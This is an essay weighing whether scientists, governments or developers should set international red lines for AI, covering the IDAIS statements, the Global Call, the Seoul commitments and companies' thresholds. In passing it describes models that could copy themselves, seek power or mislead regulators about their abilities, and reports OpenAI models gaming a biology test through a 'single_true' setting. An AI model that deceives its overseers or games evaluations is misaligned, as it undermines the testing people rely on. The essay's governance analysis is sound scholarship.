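# Who has the authority to set international red lines for AI: scientists, governments or developers?

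## What a red line is and what gives anyone the right to set one

A red line for artificial intelligence is a limit on what an AI system may do, or on what people may use it for, that nobody may ever cross. The idea comes largely from arms control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition rather than careful management. Many scientists, politicians and campaigners now want states to prohibit a few uses and abilities of AI in the same way. A prominent example is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal to governments. People disagree about who should choose what to prohibit. The scientists who study AI, the companies that develop it and the governments that could legislate about it all have some claim to decide, each on different grounds.

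Red lines are easy to mix up with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a policy, usually the developer's own, calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one: the level at which a model could coach a non-specialist into reliably producing and deploying a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer whose model gets there may be able to add safeguards and carry on. Crossing a red line is a breach however good the safeguards are. (The pledge that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul falls somewhere in between, since it concerns risks that count as "intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigates them.)

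### Limits on use and limits on behaviour

Some red lines limit how people use AI, and others limit how the system itself behaves. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a limit on use, that no AI system may decide to launch nuclear weapons. It restrains governments that might otherwise hand over that decision. The same year in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists proposed a limit on behaviour, that no model may copy itself without permission. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), to which the computer scientist Stuart Russell contributed, gives a more everyday example: an AI agent must not spy through webcams, even to help with a legitimate request. Penalties after the fact suit limits on use, as they suit other limits on human conduct, but limits on behaviour may need design rules that apply before a system goes on sale.

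National law so far mostly regulates how AI is used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions with any prohibitions on general-purpose AI mostly prohibit particular uses. The international debate, by contrast, is largely about what models can do.

A limit on behaviour is also harder to write down. Russell and the other contributors want a red line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. They admit that "no advising on weapons of mass destruction" isn't clear, because what counts as useful advice depends on what the user already knows. Self-copying is easier to define, since it consists of identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is harder, and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* raises the question of whether a system that gathers extra computing power for a harmless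 task would count. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant said that the more concrete a line is, the further it gets from the abstract danger that prompted it. Whoever drafts a red line therefore has to decide how much of the danger to leave uncovered in exchange for a rule that testers can apply.

### Four tasks and three claimants

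"Setting" a red line covers four separate jobs:

- proposing a limit, which means naming it and arguing for it;
- deciding it, exact wording included, in a way that binds other people;
- measuring whether a particular model has reached it;
- enforcing it, by stopping or punishing whoever crosses it.

Anyone can propose the rule against self-copying. Measuring compliance requires access to the model and a team able to test whether it can move its own files to another computer and start running there. Enforcing the rule requires the power to block a release or impose a fine. A group could be excellent at one of these jobs and still be the wrong group to do another. Discussions of red lines are often especially vague about measurement. *AI governance through global red lines* makes policymakers, regulators and experts jointly responsible for drawing the boundaries, then requires developers to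 prove that their systems stay inside them. This leaves open what happens when the experts and policymakers disagree.

Scientists can claim the right to set red lines because they understand best how a model might cause a disaster. Developers can claim it because they control the models, and can test them before anyone else and withhold them. Governments can claim it because only law can bind a company that has not agreed to a limit. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, say that it is up to lawmakers and federal agencies to draw the lines, as American regulators did when they banned lawn darts in 1988 after just a few deaths. Global Partners Digital (2026) argues that human rights law already binds both states and companies, so red lines against social scoring or biometric mass surveillance only apply existing rules. If so, states settled some of these lines long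 ago. It is hard to see how human rights law would apply to a model copying itself, though.

### An invented example

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack killing 100,000 people is 0.10 percent a year, and that a new model raises it to 0.15 percent by helping attackers. Expected deaths then rise by 50 a year, from 100 (0.0010 × 100,000) to 150 (0.0015 × 100,000).

The two percentages and the death toll are factual claims that are hard to establish, and the result depends heavily on them. The model would add 10 expected deaths if the new chance were 0.11 percent, and 200 if it were 0.30 percent. People who study pathogens and people who have tested the model are best placed to judge which figure is most accurate.

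Whether 50 expected deaths a year is tolerable is a different kind of question. Suppose the same model speeds up medical research enough to save 60 lives a year. Counting only expected lives, the world is better off with the model by 10 lives a year. Yet someone could accept all these figures and still reject the model, because the 60 lives are saved steadily, while the deaths, if they come, happen all at once, in one extra year out of every 2,000, and perhaps in a country that never received the medicines. Better virology would narrow the range of the percentages, but it wouldn't tell us how much worse one catastrophe is than the same number of scattered deaths.

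Risk policy has mostly not addressed the question directly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are no widely agreed criteria for when a risk passes from acceptable to intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marks a developer down because readers can only infer its risk tolerance from its capability thresholds, and recommends that companies state the maximum risk they will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. A company that did this would have to publish a statement like "an extra 0.05 percent chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000", and readers could then ask who gave it the right to accept that risk on their behalf.

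### Does knowing best give anyone the right to decide?

The argument for letting scientists decide runs like this:

1. A limit belongs at the point where the risk becomes intolerable.
2. Scientists know best where that point is.
3. Those who know best where a limit belongs should decide where it goes.
4. So scientists should decide.

The invented example casts doubt on premise 2. Scientists may be the best judges of whether the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.15 percent, but calling that risk "intolerable" involves a value judgement, and training in biology or computer science does not obviously help with it. A defender could answer that some people are wiser than others about values too, and that scientists who have spent years thinking about catastrophe may be among them.

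In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) grants that some people know better than others what a society should do. But he denies that this gives them a right to rule, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never given a ruler that sort of consent, and being right is no substitute for it. Suppose one religion is true. If knowledge conferred authority, its followers would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who honestly doubt it. Estlund concludes that a justification for coercing people has to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, a category that excludes the vicious and the crazy but includes many people who are simply mistaken.

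The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), thought this was backwards, since "because I know best" is surely a better reason than "because there are more of us". But Estlund bases his case for democracy on the model of a jury trial, not on numbers or on fairness alone (a coin toss is perfectly fair). A properly conducted trial binds the jailer even when the verdict is wrong, partly because evidence and cross-examination make a right verdict more likely, and partly because people of very different outlooks can accept the procedure. On that model, scientists would testify about AI and somebody else would set the red lines.

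*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses an article by Jason Brennan, who makes a different argument. Brennan says it is a fallacy to treat expertise as sufficient for power, and that one can avoid it by arguing instead that uninformed and irrational people should not have the vote. Applied to AI, that would be a reason to keep decisions about red lines away from legislators who do not understand the models, but not a reason to give those decisions to scientists.

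Joseph Raz's 1986 account of authority offers a better defence of the scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out his "normal justification thesis": normally, one party has authority over another if the second is likely to act better on the reasons it already has by following the first's directives than by working things out alone. A developer already has overwhelming reason not to help anyone kill 100,000 people, but it also has rivals and stands to make money from the release, so it may well misjudge the 0.15 percent. If it would do better at avoiding catastrophe by obeying a panel of scientists, the panel has authority over it even without a vote.

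This argument seems strong for developers but does much less to establish authority over everybody else. On Raz's account, an authority binds only those who would in fact do better by obeying it. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, adds that deferring to an expert helps only people who can reliably tell who the expert is. In a divided society, those with reason to defer would defer to different experts, so no expert would have authority over the whole society. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, raises a related worry about Raz's own requirement that people be able to know an authority is legitimate. Stephen Darwall objects, as the encyclopedia also reports, that a client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions without being answerable to the adviser for ignoring them.

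Raz also held that a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one, is the ability to secure coordination. Coordination matters for AI red lines because one developer's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. A panel that developers can ignore does not coordinate them, so Raz's test tends to favour whoever can make them all stop together.

Viehoff leaves scientists a narrower role. He distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts from the claim that experts should fill posts whose authority comes from elsewhere. He thinks experts have no right to such posts, but that those who design institutions may consider expertise when filling them. Scientists could then staff a body that sets red lines, but its authority would not come from their knowledge.

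### Legitimacy beyond the state

These arguments mostly concern a state and its citizens, whereas an international limit on AI would bind people in many countries who share no electorate. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) address rule across borders and distinguish two meanings of legitimacy, having the right to rule and being widely believed to have it. They find the usual tests for the right itself inadequate. The consent of states is not enough, because a government that systematically abuses its own citizens cannot confer legitimacy it lacks. The consent of democratic states is better, but a weak state hardly joins freely if staying out would harm it badly. Global democracy would require a world public, which does not exist.

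Under their own standard, an institution still presumptively needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It should also respect basic human rights, deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver much better, and behave roughly as its own rules and stated goals say it will. Since outsiders can seldom check these things directly, the institution must produce reliable information about itself and let them contest its goals. Persistent secrecy counts against it, as it would against a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the engine.

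A developer that sets limits for models only it can inspect is in the position of that seller. A scientific panel might meet every standard of openness and still lack any state's consent. On this view, China's consent would add no legitimacy if its government counts as illegitimate, yet a limit that left China out would deliver far less benefit. Buchanan and Keohane also want institutions to stay open to revising their goals, while a red line is supposed to stay fixed. The two are compatible if the institution can redraw the line but the companies and states it restrains cannot do so on their own.

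### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

One well-known proposal would give both scientists and the public a say. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's website has since listed 134,015 signatures. Russell, who signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". By the definition above, it is not quite a red line either, because it includes conditions for lifting the prohibition.

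The structure partly meets Estlund's objection, because scientists can veto lifting the prohibition but cannot lift it alone. However, the statement doesn't specify who certifies that either condition holds. Someone would have to decide who counts as a scientist, whether that includes developers' employees, who have seen most of the data, and how much dissent a "broad" consensus can contain. They would also have to decide which public must buy in, and whether it does so through a referendum, a parliament or an opinion poll. Governments would probably make these decisions, since only states can impose or repeal a prohibition, and would then hold much of the power that the statement appears to divide between scientists and the public.

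Opinion polls are the obvious evidence of buy-in, and the institute released a national US poll with the statement. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) reports that 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent supported robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Hardin does not give the sample size. He also quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. Tegmark seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, which counts everyone who was undecided as an opponent.

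A poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a coalition's statement of AI principles, surveyed 1,004 likely US voters through web panels in March 2026 and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. Respondents preferred human control to speed by eight to one, 72 percent thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms, and 69 percent wanted a conditional ban on superintelligence. Both polls come from campaigns for stricter rules and cover only one country.

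These results show what Americans want done, but not whether they would trust companies, governments, scientists or international bodies to set the limits. The closest evidence is the 64 percent who made scientific agreement a condition, but someone could want scientists to agree before a project goes ahead without wanting them to write the rule.

A good poll about trust would measure legitimacy in Buchanan and Keohane's second sense, the belief that some body has the right to decide. It could not show that the body has that right or that respondents consent to its authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher A. John Simmons holds that behaviour counts as tacit consent only if everyone understands it that way and dissenting would not be too harmful to the dissenter. Hardly anyone filling in a web questionnaire thinks they are taking on a duty to obey. Polls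 can, however, be evidence against claims about what the public will accept. The 64 and 69 percent results would count against an American politician's claim that voters would never accept a limit on superintelligence, even after a discount for who paid for the questions.

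## The case for scientists, and its limits

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met for two days in Beijing and agreed on five red lines for AI. The meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first in 2023. The Safe AI Forum runs the series. According to the organisers' overview, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, it takes no money from corporate AI labs.

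AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, counted 24 signatories. Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. But the list also included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and senior people from two Chinese developers, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance. Two other signatories ran the Safe AI Forum. No signatory gave an affiliation with a leading American AI company. The organisers' overview names the conveners but describes no procedure for choosing who attends or signs.

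Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless humans have expressly agreed and helped, which rules out building a new system as capable as itself;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
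- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

Three of these red lines prohibit a model from having a certain ability, so a model that could mount a ruinous cyberattack would cross the line even if nobody ever asked it to. This is strict but practical, because testers can look for an ability before release. However, the signatories attached no figures to the words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently". A biologist can estimate how much a model helps a would-be weapon designer, but whether that much help is "substantial" enough to prohibit is partly a value judgement.

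The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to use rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. Testing is the most familiar of these methods, and it explains the fifth line, because a test reveals little if the model can hide what it can do. Even if the model hides nothing, a failed attempt at self-copying shows only that the testers' methods didn't get it to work, and someone with better tools might succeed later.

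They also wanted governments to register large training runs, and countries to open their markets only to those whose regulations passed an international audit. Developers and government funders were to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. (One signatory, Zhang Hongjiang, was publicly asking for 10 or 15 percent that same month.)

On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the developer 01.AI. The organisers' release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials were enthusiastic but does not name them or mention any promises. AI Safety in China pointed out that the statement did not commit Zhipu or ByteDance to anything either.

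### From Beijing to London

The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, was about enforcement. Its participants specified who would judge compliance, which the Beijing text had left vague. Developers would make a high-confidence case for safety to a national AI safety authority before deploying any model above a set threshold, and independent auditors would check that case. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) adds that the national authorities would agree with one another on incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. In the text that Noema published as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the signatories concede that states will eventually have to go further. Zhang Ya-Qin, a convener, claimed afterwards that many governments, including China's, had drawn on IDAIS statements in making policy, but gave no example.

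The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai focused on deception by AI systems. The signatories concluded that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their developers' controls. They called for "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They again took their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

The fifth dialogue met in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Its theme was attacks that AI makes possible, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The declaration contains an unusually checkable forecast that within a year, people with minimal resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. The full text appears in Chinese and English in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*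 (2026).

The signatories of the London text want governments and developers to set cyber capability thresholds jointly, in a legal compact, though the text doesn't use the phrase "red line". A model that reached a threshold would be tested and its release delayed, not necessarily permanently. In 2024 the signatories had held that no system should be able to mount seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. Two years later they described frontier systems that execute operations which once took specialists weeks. Models had therefore probably come close to this Beijing line and may have crossed it, but no institution was responsible for deciding whether they had.

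### The Global Call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* drew signatories from a much wider group than IDAIS did. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Its launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), counted more than 70 organisations and 200 individuals, including 10 Nobel laureates and 9 former heads of state or ministers. The totals have since passed 90 organisations and 300 individuals. Many signatories, such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the actor Stephen Fry, are not AI scientists. Others, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, work for developers.

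The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but did not say which ones. The organisers list examples, from nuclear launch decisions to child sexual abuse material, but say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any in particular, and leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* made fun of this. There is a case for leaving the list open, though, because a fixed list would have lost some signatories and had scientists and celebrities making a choice that the organisers think belongs partly to diplomats.

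Governments had not reached the agreement by early December 2026. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) still describes global guardrails as something to secure, perhaps through Britain's presidency of the G20, and only if the United States and China take part. There had been movement in September. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines on 7 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. AI also came up during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #82*. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* organisers had outlined a more modest outcome for 2026, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them. The campaign was behind even on that goal in late September, when its organisers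 were still asking governments to open negotiations.

On 24 September, two of the Global Call's organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, joined a third group in issuing a statement headed "As countries come together on AI, we urge limiting recursive self-improvement". This time they did choose a red line. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work of building more capable AI systems, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to limit it until developers can do it safely. The statement objects that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. It asks governments to use those limits as the starting point for one common threshold that outsiders verify.

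The signatories also want clear liability and an independent authority with power over models that companies use only internally. They want auditors to decide what to test and be free to publish the results, companies to report serious incidents publicly, and governments to prepare ways to shut systems down. Twenty-two organisations and nine individuals had signed by 28 September. That is far fewer than signed the Global Call, but the statement was only four days old, so it would be unfair to conclude that naming a red line put people off. The signatories ask for independent scientists to be "at the table" when states negotiate, but they do not ask for scientists to make the decisions.

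### Assessing risk without prescribing limits

Two other bodies of scientists have official mandates and do not campaign. Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the first, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of an advisory panel, while the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content. Stephen Clare, a lead writer, told China Daily that the report was meant to give decision-makers a shared evidence base, because there was little consensus on the technical facts.

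The latest edition, published in February 2026, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunction (including loss of control) and systemic effects such as those on jobs. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the experts found that technical safeguards are improving but still have serious limitations. Misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

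The second body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and asked it for an annual summary report that is relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The Secretary-General proposes 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them to serve as individuals. The Assembly appointed the first 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Their first report was due in July 2026 at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which is open to all 193 member states, according to UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*.

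States helped choose the experts on these bodies, but not those in IDAIS. In exchange, the experts do not recommend prohibitions. Some people want the UN panel to do more. The Global Call's organisers suggested that it publish a brief on which red lines are clear and verifiable. This is probably within its mandate, since whether testers can check a rule is a technical question. The open letter in Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) went further, calling on the panel's co-chairs and UN leaders to convene a special session on artificial general intelligence. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and also signed the IDAIS statements and the Global Call. A sceptical government might hold that against the report, though the involvement of the nominated panel and a hundred other experts offers some protection.

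### Three precedents

Advocates of scientific leadership often point to Asilomar. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for experiments judged more dangerous. They advised against the riskiest experiments altogether. The following year the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

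The biologists could do this because they ran the laboratories, whereas Bengio and Russell have no frontier model to withhold. The nearest equivalent today would be a pledge by the AI companies' own researchers to stop certain training runs. When Pachocki signed the Global Call, he asked governments to act but did not promise that OpenAI would refrain from such runs.

More than 100 experts met at Asilomar again in April 2026 to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The organisers then adopted principles based on the discussion (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*). The host, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, expressed doubts about self-restraint in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, arguing that companies usually learn of serious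 risks long before governments do, yet have often stopped short of restricting commercially valuable models.

IDAIS more closely resembles the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought Soviet, American and other scientists together in private to discuss nuclear weapons. The participants came as individuals, worked on technical problems such as how to detect a secret nuclear test, and took what they learned back to their governments. The organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders. Many historians give the conferences some credit for the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. It is hard to say how much they contributed, because governments negotiated and signed the treaties, and the Soviet and American governments had their own reasons to want them.

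In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it. States were already discussing such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of them formally objects.

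Under that rule, the convention's seventh review conference, in November 2026, failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Halfway through the week, 98 states had supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 parties. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and, on the last, refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States instead promised to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will continue drafting until 2028, and their expert group will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news site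 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

Eleven years after the letter, the scientists had persuaded many states, but there was still no treaty. More expertise would hardly have helped. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blamed the consensus rule for what he called an "empty agreement", but the rule is meant to keep militarily powerful states in the talks. A coalition could write a ban without them, as one did for landmines in 1997, but it would not bind Russian or American forces.

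### Whose experts, and whose harms?

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argue in "AI safety on whose terms?" (*Science*, 2023) that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide by itself which risks and harms matter. This objection applies to the signatories of IDAIS and the Global Call, since nobody elected or appointed them. They can fairly reply that they don't need a mandate to make a proposal. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made roughly that argument in a keynote covered by *Communications of the ACM*, saying that scientists share what they know and politicians work towards agreement on the boundaries.

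But Aguirre also said the Global Call shows "a very strong consensus", which a list of signatures can't establish. The organisers invite people "of significant standing or achievement" to sign, and they review each submission. More than 300 people signed, but we don't know how many would have refused.

Some distinguished experts disagree about the risks of AI. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign. He has attributed recent security incidents mainly to engineering failures, not to existential risk, according to Reuters (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue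 more generally, in "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" (2024), that forecasters have neither a relevant track record nor a tested theory from which to derive those probabilities.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to set a red line by calculating expected deaths, but it matters less for some lines. If the incidents were engineering failures, they are a decent argument for containment standards, which the 400 asked for. People who disagree widely about extinction can still agree that a model under test should not break into outside computers. Agreement is much harder on limiting recursive self-improvement, because its benefits could be enormous and the case for stopping depends heavily on the disputed risk.

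AI ethics researchers have disputed which dangers should be regulated. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to an open letter calling for a pause in training powerful models. They wrote that the harms worth regulating come from systems already in use, including the exploitation of workers, data theft and the concentration of power. Civil society groups at the Bletchley summit made a similar case in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, citing software that manages workers' pay, automated decisions on welfare benefits, and biometric systems in migration and schools.

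Writers on the Global South add that these harms fall unevenly. Abeba Birhane's "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa" (2020) argues that imported systems reflect the values and interests of the Western companies that built them, and that they hold back local alternatives. Rachel Adams's book *The New Empire of AI* (2024) describes an industry that widens the gap between rich and poor countries. In *Governments must act now*, The Elders also want AI safety to cover social, political and economic effects.

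The five Beijing lines are vulnerable here because none of them would stop a welfare agency from wrongly cutting off a claimant. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed them, offered a defence in remarks that AI Safety in China summarised, arguing that states have an obvious common interest in preventing loss of control, so this risk calls for global rules, while each country might govern the risks of ordinary use for itself. That division works reasonably well for a country with a capable regulator, but is less reassuring for one with little leverage over a foreign supplier.

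The Global Call is less open to the objection, since its examples include social scoring, mass surveillance and manipulative interactions with children. Adams signed it, as did Juan Manuel Santos, chair of The Elders. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, the group AI4NGO supports red lines while working to bring excluded people into the debate.

Priorities also don't divide neatly between scientists and everyone else. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue. Brookings reports in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first. Most of the other groups put safety first. A scientist who takes a list of prohibitions to those governments may find that many of them want to discuss access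 to the technology before limits on it.

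## The case for developers, and its limits

The company that trained a dangerous model can keep it off the market by not releasing it, which neither the Beijing signatories nor the UN panel can do. Developers also learn what a model can do before anyone else. In August 2026 OpenAI spent a few days evaluating an unreleased model called Astra, concluded one night that it might have "critical" hacking abilities, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). An international inspectorate could hardly have acted faster, and would probably have needed OpenAI's help to know that the model needed inspecting.

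Developers can also fix a bad test quickly. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were right. Some intermediate versions of the company's models inferred that there was only one, from a setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that staff found the flaw in the models' transcripts, and that it was one reason the company retired the test. OpenAI had been treating a score of 30 percent as a warning sign. If a treaty had made that score the legal limit, dozens of governments would have had to agree on a replacement.

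These are good reasons for developers to do much of the measuring and to adjust technical thresholds as tests improve, but much weaker reasons for them to decide how much danger other people should live with.

### Who decides what is "intolerable"?

The main international agreement on developers' limits lets each developer set its own. On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the commitments published in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, describes these as risks "deemed by it" to be intolerable, meaning by the company.

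Governments have an advisory role. A company should take input on its thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", keep them in line with international agreements that its government has joined, and explain how it chose them. It promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below a threshold. That promise comes close to a red line, but there is no penalty for breaking it, and the company decides where the threshold is, whether a model has reached it, and whether the safeguards have brought the risk back down.

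On the second day of the summit, 27 countries and the EU made a more ambitious promise, agreeing in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) to work on shared thresholds for severe risk. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives help with biological and chemical weapons as an example of such a risk. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, however, had just promised to set thresholds of its own.

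Ministers were supposed to discuss proposals at the next summit, in France, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Declaration on Commitments to Address Severe AI Risks*. But the declaration from that summit, in February 2025, contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain still refused to sign it. In September 2026, campaigners were still asking governments for a single common threshold on recursive self-improvement.

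Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two and a half years after the Seoul summit, the only thresholds in use were still those that companies had written for themselves.

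### Three companies' thresholds

The frontier safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are fairly easy to compare because all three include a threshold for help with biological weapons. The table uses Anthropic's policy of February 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

| Developer | Threshold | What it triggers | Who decides | Who may change the policy |
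|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using such weapons | Stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | The board, after consulting a trust with no financial stake in the company |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Strong safeguards before release, and security controls during development | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group | The same people, by the same process |
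| Google DeepMind | Enough help to poorly or moderately resourced attackers to add expected harm on a severe scale | A written safety case before release, and tighter security | An internal governance body | The company |

All three companies may release a model that has reached the threshold once they are satisfied with its safeguards. The wording of the thresholds also differs. A model that helped novices a good deal but left real attacks unlikely could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

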